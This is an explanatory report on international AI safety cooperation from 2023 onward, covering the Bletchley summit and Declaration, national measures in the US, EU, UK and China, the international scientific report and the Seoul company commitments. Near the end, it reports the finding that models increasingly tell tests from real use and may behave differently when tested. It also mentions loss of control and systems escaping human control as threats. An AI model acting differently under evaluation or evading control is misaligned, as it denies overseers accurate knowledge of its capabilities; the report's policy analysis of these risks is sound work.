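# International cooperation on AI safety and standards in 2023

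## What governments were trying to coordinate, and with what means

Governments cooperate on AI safety to agree on how dangerous advanced AI models are, how to test them, and what to expect of the companies that build them. Many of their arrangements for doing this date from 2023. That year, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the G7 group of large democracies wrote a code of conduct for developers through its Hiroshima Process. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government technical body that evaluates AI models and studies how to evaluate them. Pairs of governments also worked on shared terms and standards.

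The Bletchley Declaration, which countries agreed at the summit, uses the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Few companies could build one. The Biden administration named four American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" in its July 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people in most of the world could soon use it through a web browser. At the start of 2023, no government had settled rules for frontier models, and most had no developer of such models on their own territory to regulate.

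*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries. Harms from AI cross borders. Competing states may also neglect safety. But competition can also work against an agreement, because a government that fears falling behind would like limits on everyone else and has a motive to spare its own companies.

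### Risks, tests and standards

Governments could try to agree on an account of the risks, on tests, or on standards, and agreeing on one does not guarantee agreement on the others. For example, officials in two countries may agree that a model should never help a novice make a biological weapon. They then need an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One team might give the model a biology exam, while another watches novices attempt laboratory work with its help. The two teams could reach opposite conclusions because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a non-expert build a weapon. Even if both countries use the same test, someone has to decide which results require a company to add safeguards or delay a release. This is the role of a technical standard, a published document, agreed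 in a standards body, that sets out requirements or methods others can follow and be checked against. Checking whether they meet the standard is called conformity assessment.

Participants at the Bletchley summit made more progress on risks than on standards or domestic rules. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though they disagreed about which risks should come first. They agreed that the world needed common, scientifically measurable safety standards but did not settle what those should be. Many also thought countries could keep different domestic rules if the rules were interoperable, meaning that complying with one country's rules helps a developer comply with another's.

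Governments can cooperate on tests to different degrees. In the most limited form, they use the same method and each runs it separately. Even this requires care, because changes to the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score significantly. Governments can also share results, which saves a second team the work but may oblige the first to hand over trade secrets or descriptions of dangerous capabilities. The closest form of cooperation is mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. A government that signs such an agreement gives up its own check, so it has to trust both the foreign tester and the test. In 2023 the tests were not yet good enough for this. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 warning from the UK institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, which meant there were no safety certificates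 for other countries to recognise.

### The domestic measures

The major powers each entered the talks with their own AI measures, which differed in type as well as content.

The United States began with voluntary commitments that no law enforces. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to share information on risks with one another and with governments, to protect their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and to let outsiders report vulnerabilities. The other four covered marking AI-generated content, publishing each system's capabilities and limits, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House fact sheet names no outside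 tester and no penalty for breaking the commitments. Washington said it had consulted 20 governments, a list that does not include China: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Australia, New Zealand, India, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and Chile. Eight more companies, including Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability, signed up on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Officials called the commitments a bridge to government action, and an executive order followed within weeks.

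President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a reporting duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.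 The order also directed the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like the American ones, and gave Commerce 270 days to plan international work on AI standards, possibly including terminology. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) eleven days later, instructed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order.

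The European Union chose legislation, but its AI Act was under negotiation for almost all of 2023. EU Reporter notes that the European Commission welcomed a political agreement on 9 December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2024). Its obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date for full roll-out. The Act's threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have met the European threshold but not the American one. No developer had to comply with both, because the United States dropped its threshold before the European obligations began to apply.

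The UK government proposed no new law at first. In its white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. It planned no new AI regulator, but expected to place a legal duty on the existing ones later unless monitoring showed that the principles worked without it. This approach governs the use of AI, so it suits a bank or hospital that adopts a model better than it suits the company that trained the model. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman trace in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) how ChatGPT added to doubts about the approach. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but had not done so when they wrote.

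China had binding rules in force before any of the others. Seven central bodies issued the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Their standard for a safe model overlaps only partly with the one at Bletchley. Providers must prevent discrimination, protect personal data and label generated images and video, but they must also uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion. A foreign government could adopt the first three duties with few changes, but it could hardly test for compliance with the last two.

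### One model, eleven jurisdictions

Suppose a Californian company finishes a model early in 2024, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and offers it in ten other jurisdictions: the EU, the UK, China, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, India, Brazil and Australia.

Under the executive order, the US government can require a company to describe a model's training run, state who holds the model's weights and how the company protects them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack the model to find its flaws. The reporting requirement does not give the government power to block the model's release, or to run its own tests if the company refuses.

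China can require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for an AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Its inspectors can require the company providing the service to explain where the training data came from and how workers labelled them. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, meaning block it.

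In early 2024, the EU had only general laws, such as data protection law, to apply to the model. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*, the finished AI Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can step in when a company's documents prove insufficient or when its scientific panel warns of systemic risk, and that a company that refuses access faces fines. A 2026 Commission implementing regulation covers how such evaluations work.

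Britain can enforce existing statutes, such as the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010, against particular uses of the model, but it can only make requests about the model itself. In this simplified example, the other seven governments are in the same position.

Officials in all eleven can open an account and question the model like any customer, but only after its release and with its safeguards switched on. Pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or someone outside the company evaluates a model before its public release, requires access that the company has to grant. A foreign government without a legal claim to that access can bargain only with its market or its expertise. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that Britain lacks the direct influence of the United States over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets, and has far less economic weight than China.

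If each of the eleven governments ran tests and wanted to rely on the tests of all the others, arranging this in pairs would take 55 agreements (11 × 10 ÷ 2, because each agreement covers two governments). A twelfth participant would add another 11. A common method would require only one document, which each government would adopt once.

The comparison makes the common method look somewhat better than it is. For this one Californian model, ten agreements with Washington would be enough if every government were content with an American test. The other 45 start to matter when Japan wants to use a British result, or when the next model comes from another country. A common method also achieves less, because eleven governments that share one may still each run the test themselves if none has promised to accept another's result. A single text among eleven parties is slow to negotiate when each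 can object to any clause. The case for starting with the method is that it costs little and that sharing or accepting results makes little sense without it.

### Forums and instruments

Cooperation is bilateral when two governments deal directly with each other. A plurilateral forum, such as the G7, has limited membership, while a multilateral one, such as the United Nations, is open to all or nearly all states. These terms are used loosely, and the British white paper lists the G7 as "multilateral". Bilateral talks suit detailed work such as writing a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement of one framework to those of another. But when many countries want the same thing, each pair needs its own agreement. A forum with wide membership avoids that problem but tends to produce general language. The UK government said that UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI had the broadest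 international reach of any text then in force, but the Recommendation is a statement of ethics and does not cover the testing of frontier models.

In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which would bind the states that ratified it. The treaty was completed in 2024. Nearly everything else that governments agreed on AI in 2023 was non-binding: declarations, principles and codes of conduct. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers find such instruments insufficient for a technology that experts widely regard as high-risk. Several participants at Bletchley agreed and suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. But officials can finish a non-binding text in months and revise it when the technology changes, and governments that would refuse a treaty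 may sign it.

Legal force also does not guarantee that a measure will last. Executive Order 14110 imposed duties on companies but was revoked after less than fifteen months. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, are not binding but have been in place since May 2019. Under these principles, AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The G20, which includes China, drew on them for its own principles. In 2023, the G7 built its Hiroshima principles on them, and British guidance on automated decisions also used them. Executive Order 14110 defined AI in nearly the same words as the OECD had in 2019. Negotiators therefore had a shared vocabulary before they met, which saved them work. But the Principles predate ChatGPT and do not include a method for testing models, which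 is what governments lacked in 2023.

### Main events of 2023

- January: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) releases its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, six months before the companies' commitments, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
- February: the Netherlands and South Korea host a summit on responsible AI in the military domain.
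- 29 March: the UK government presents its white paper on AI regulation.
- May: the G7 begins the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency. In Washington, President Biden and Vice President Harris meet the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 10 July: China issues its Interim Measures on generative AI.
- 21 July: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 15 August: China's Interim Measures take effect.
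- 4 September: the UK publishes five objectives for its summit.
- 12 September: eight more companies join the White House commitments.
- 25 October: the UK publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
- 27 October: the UK publishes a paper on safety processes for developers, and seven companies release their own safety policies.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and the G7 publishes the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct.
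- 1 November: countries at the AI Safety Summit agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November: governments and companies at the summit agree a plan for testing models before release. Countries back a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UK sets out the launch of its AI Safety Institute.
- 9 December: the European Commission welcomes the political agreement on the AI Act.

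## The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 ministers, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* quotes Matt Clifford, one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, as saying that the event was organised in ten weeks.

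The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world

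The summit's scope was narrower than this list suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) described AI safety as the prevention of almost any kind of harm from AI, but limited the summit to two categories of risk. One was misuse, such as planning a biological attack or cyberattack with a model's help. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. The document left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

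### Guests and sessions

Clifford wrote in October that the venue had room for only about 100 people. Companies would qualify if they were "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He denied that this was a way to "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller firms, and said it would put the companies with potentially dangerous systems under proper scrutiny.

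The UK government's final guest list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the British, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and related organisations. The list did not strictly follow Clifford's rule, since the 40 included the trade body techUK and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm. They also included China's Alibaba and Tencent, but UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) notes that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

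People outside government found the process opaque. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, report that non-government participants learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit. UK visas took three weeks on average, so a researcher who needed one had about a week to spare at best. Hall and Ray credit the summit with including governments such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Rwanda, but found that European and American research institutions filled much of the rest of the list.

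Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, opened the first day. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke from the same stage. Delegates then split into eight roundtables closed to the press. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society. In the other four, they discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

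The conclusions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) were more measured than Sunak's remarks a week earlier about a risk of human extinction. The group on misuse concluded that models at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It also raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development.

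On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting of companies, experts and what Britain called a small group of "like-minded" governments, while Donelan met ministers. US Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended, and Singapore's prime minister took part by video, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The testing plan and scientific report agreed that day are separate from the Declaration.

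### The wording of the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier models by comparison with "today's most advanced models". The definition also includes some narrow AI (systems built for a specific task) whose capabilities could cause harm.

Unlike Biden's executive order, this definition has no numerical threshold. The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, a model equal to GPT-4 will always count as frontier AI. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, the same model stops qualifying once better ones appear. A regulator would have to choose between these readings, but the signatories could leave the question open because none of their promises depends on whether a particular model qualifies.

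The Bletchley Declaration first lists concerns about AI in general, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories expect substantial risks from intentional misuse and from unintended control problems, in which a model doesn't do what people intend. They are most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They say these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

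They also acknowledge the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

The agenda for frontier risk has two parts. The first is to identify the risks that concern all the countries and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and technical expertise inside government. The signatories do not specify who should run the tests, which models need them, or what result should stop a release.

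How firmly the governments committed themselves depends on the verb they chose and on the qualifications they attached to it:

| Verb | What follows it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Work together on the broad range of AI risks | Through existing forums and other initiatives |
| Resolve | Intensify cooperation, and bring in more countries, to identify, understand and act on frontier risks | Action only "as appropriate" |
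| Resolve | Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | No budget or deadline |
| Resolve | Sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | No required result |
| Encourage | Developers and others to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Transparency that is "context-appropriate" |
| Recognise | Countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which could include categories of risk | "Where appropriate", and based on "national circumstances" |
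| Note | The relevance of cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct | "Where appropriate" |
| Look forward to | Meeting again in 2024 | No host or date |

In the second row, countries resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies only "act". A government could therefore study a risk for years, take no action, and still meet the commitment.

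In the second part of the agenda, the signatories also accept that their approaches may differ because of national circumstances. If tests showed that a new model helps novices make a biological weapon, one signatory could ban the model, another could ask the company for better safeguards, and a third could wait for more evidence, and all three would have complied with the Declaration. A government would have to withdraw from the dialogue and abandon safety research altogether to clearly break it.

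These qualifications also made a joint text possible. The domestic measures of the United States, the EU and China differed so much that it is hard to think of a specific policy all three would have signed. The closest thing to a procedural commitment was to keep meeting. The signatories express this only as an expectation in the last line, although they also mention future AI safety summits among the places where they will cooperate. By the end of the second day, South Korea and France had agreed to host the next summits.

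### The invitation to China

Sunak's government invited China to the summit during a row over alleged Chinese spying in the British Parliament. Downing Street responded that Britain "must be in the room" with China, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her warning that Beijing regards AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She argued that, given China's record on international law, no reasonable person would expect it to abide by what the summit agreed. She also thought the worries that had led ministers to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network should have guided the guest list. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative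 leader, said engagement made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who favoured a tougher China policy, supported the invitation but saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then act independently.

These points make a serious case against inviting China. China would gain prestige and some insight into its rivals' plans, while other countries would receive a promise they could not rely on. The invitation was also hard to reconcile with Britain's security policy. As Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes, the government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and the United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

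Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later developed this argument more fully. A terrorist group that misuses a model, or a system that escapes human control, could cause mass casualties in China as well as in Britain. Rival governments share an interest in preventing both, even if they distrust each other and compete in other areas. Carnegie still considers much technical cooperation with China inadvisable and recommends carefully limited engagement. Chatham House adds that China was one of the leading countries in AI capabilities and had already written detailed regulations, so other governments could learn from it.

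For the Declaration itself, the case for inviting China was better than Truss's case against it. The Declaration did not require governments to share secrets, and China could gain little by breaking such loose promises. Truss's objection would carry more weight against an arrangement for sharing test results or details of a dangerous capability, where one side could take information without sharing any.

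China participated fully in the first day. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that Wu called for cooperation at the opening session and that his delegation urged more representation for developing countries. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. China then joined the Declaration without publishing a reservation or separate wording.

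Accounts of the second day differ on whether China took part. Reuters first reported that no Chinese representatives had joined the day's talks. On 3 November, China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. Britain had not listed him among the participants, he was missing from the group photograph, and a British spokesperson declined to comment. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries.

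Wu most likely sat with Donelan's ministers rather than with Sunak's group. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* supports this by describing China as invited only to the ministerial meeting, but Hall and Ray place Wu at the closed meetings of government leaders. China did not join the plan for testing models, and its ministry would not explain why.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought an agreement with it impossible. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China signed the declaration. But Truss, who had opposed the invitation, had predicted that China would not honour an agreement, and its signature could not disprove that.

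### Criticism and the organisers' replies

#### Extreme risks and present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". The signatories included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They objected that the event was closed and "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They pointed to harms that were already happening: algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and police forces that use discredited prediction software.

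Harris made a similar point in London on the afternoon of 1 November, while delegates were at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. But she asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man when a faulty algorithm takes away his healthcare plan, or for a young father when biased facial recognition sends him to prison. She said AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk". She wanted a broader agenda but did not oppose the summit, and the next day she praised Sunak for bringing governments and companies together.

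The UK government had already replied in the introductory guidance that other forums were dealing with these harms and the summit should not duplicate their work. In the chair's summary, it added that participants did not see work on frontier risks and existing harms as mutually exclusive, and wanted both tackled with the same urgency. The summit also spent some time on present harms. A roundtable led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", much as Harris had argued. On the second day, some ministers raised deepfakes and the many elections due in 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023).

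In the Declaration, governments affirm that bias and privacy need attention, so critics overstated the case if they meant that the summit ignored present harms. But they were right about the outcome, since the two-part agenda covers only frontier risk. Hall and Ray suggest this may be because governments can unite more easily around vague long-term risks than around copyright or election disinformation, which already divide them.

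#### Large companies

The open letter also accused the government of letting a few corporations shape the rules for their own products. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare noted before the event that the guest list left out unions, civil liberties groups and children's organisations, and argued that the four official pre-summit events could not replace these groups' expertise. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. She welcomed testing before release but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reports. Executives of medium-sized technology firms complained to Axios that they had no way to take part.

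Clifford replied that the companies were there for governments to question, and some of that happened. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters that the companies' safety policies sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". The roundtable on developers concluded that such policies were only a baseline and did not replace government standards and regulation. Scientists at another table wanted companies to keep the burden of proving safety and warned against a concentration of power like that on the internet. The chair's summary also records a discussion of market concentration.

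The guest list had more academic and civil society bodies than industry ones, but it had no trade union, although unions represent many of the people whose jobs AI will change. Van Huffelen asked for workers and "ordinary people" to attend future summits. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who chaired the scientists' table, called inclusivity the most important issue and said decision-makers had to learn to hear the public, not just consult it.

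#### No binding duties

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the Declaration for not including steps towards regulation and for overlooking how far countries differed. Harris did not mention the Declaration in her London speech, but she called companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and warned that, without strong government oversight, some companies choose profit over their customers' safety. Van Huffelen left the first day convinced that "we need to regulate as fast as we can".

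Clifford called the Declaration "a foundation for future conversations and future science", and the organisers did not claim to have produced rules. In the chair's summary, the UK government listed stronger ideas that participants had raised and would return to at later summits. One was that governments would presume some models dangerous until developers proved them safe, and a model would have to pass set "gates" before release. Another was that governments would test models early in training. Participants also suggested official limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its users, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

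Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of the criticism. It is still a fair defence of a first meeting, because governments could hardly set a pass mark for tests that did not yet exist. But they could have set a date for deciding on one of these ideas.

### What the governments agreed and left open

The Declaration's main achievement was getting the United States, China and the EU to accept, in the same words, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The British government told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. After signing, it was harder for any of them to dismiss the subject as science fiction, and CSIS judged in 2024 that AI safety was "firmly entrenched" as a policy concern. ChatGPT, which had already alarmed many governments, and Biden's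 executive order, issued the same week, also contributed to this.

Sunak said that the world had lacked a shared understanding of the risks "until this week". Governments had agreed on something closer to a shared list, since participants still disagreed about which risks should come first. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, also considered the summit a success, at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But he based this on the "concrete announcements", such as the testing plan and the scientific report, and counted the Declaration among the "warm words".

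The governments did not decide how much danger is too much, who should measure it, or what duties a country has to the others when it finds a dangerous model on its own territory. They also left open whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. Some participants valued the transparency and research that open models allow. But the roundtable on unpredictable advances pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, even if it proves dangerous. A country that permits such a release therefore makes the decision for all the others, and the Declaration does not even require it to warn them.

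## What the summit set in motion: the scientific report and later meetings

Participants at Bletchley left most of the hard questions for later meetings. In its chair's summary, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" that they had discussed and agreed to take up again:

1. A legal footing for voluntary commitments, and common, scientifically measurable safety standards.
2. Proof of safety before release for some models, with a presumption of danger until then and "gates" to pass.
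3. Government tests during training, and tools to forecast a model's capabilities before training.
4. Limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its users.
5. Safety tests in deployment, because some risks depend on the setting, and an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.
6. The treatment of open-source models, with their risks and benefits.
7. Action against the use of models to interfere with elections.
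8. Equity, meaning that the benefits of AI and protection from its harms reach as many people as possible.

Governments promised only to discuss these ideas again, a promise that any later summit could easily keep. A stricter test is whether a later meeting turned one of the ideas into a commitment or a rule.

### The scientific report

On the second day of the summit, 29 countries and the European Union, one country more than had agreed the Declaration, backed a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to chair the work, and it supplied the secretariat. The report would summarise the best existing studies, without new research, and identify where more were needed. It was to be published before the next summit.

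Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel but do not choose who writes the report. Bengio leads a group of independent academics who draft it. The panel and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on the drafts, and the writers then decide what to change. Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because their delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's procedure is faster and does not let governments delete unwelcome findings, but they can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

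The report's terms rule out policy recommendations, probably because the countries at Bletchley already had very different rules, though the British statement says only that the report should inform policy. China and the United States could both support a summary of evidence without accepting each other's approach. As a result, the report cannot settle any of the eight proposals. A government can learn from it how reliable current tests are, but has to decide for itself whether to hold back a model that fails one.

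The interim edition came out in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, with 75 contributing experts, including panel members nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The British terms had confined the report to frontier AI, but it covered general-purpose AI and included effects on jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment. This gave critics of the narrow Bletchley agenda some of what they had asked for. The experts disagreed about how fast capabilities would improve and how plausible a loss of control was. They also found that no existing method could give a quantitative guarantee of a model's safety.

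The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 experts and an OECD nominee on the panel. It covered much the same risks with more evidence, including that a leading company had raised its own rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The International AI Safety Report also described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

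For the second full edition, in February 2026, more than 100 experts narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped separate treatment of copyright, privacy and the environment. They reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so evaluators can miss a dangerous capability. This is a problem for the first proposal on the list, because standards depend on reliable measurement.

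The United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one.

### Seoul: companies set their own limits

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders also supported cooperation between AI safety institutes. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration or the ministerial statement.

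The ministers made the more specific promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. They would decide together when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for instance by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The second proposal on the Bletchley list depends on such a threshold, because it needs a standard for deciding which models pass.

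Companies moved faster, through a separate agreement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen of them, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. China's Zhipu AI signed, although its government stayed out of the official texts. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* sets out the main promises. Before the next summit, in France in early 2025, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured risks and the threshold at which it would consider them "intolerable" unless mitigated. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which is a weak, private version of the third proposal.

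These commitments brought conditions for releasing models into company policy, but each company sets its own threshold. Suppose one company considers any meaningful help to novices with a biological weapon intolerable, while another objects only if a model can guide them through the whole process. If tests then show that a new model helps with some of the steps, the first company would have to hold it back and the second could release it, and both would have kept their commitments. The ministers' shared thresholds could have closed this gap. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

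### Did the companies comply?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies had joined the original sixteen. According to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six, which include all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

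The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed in February 2025. It found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the pledge.

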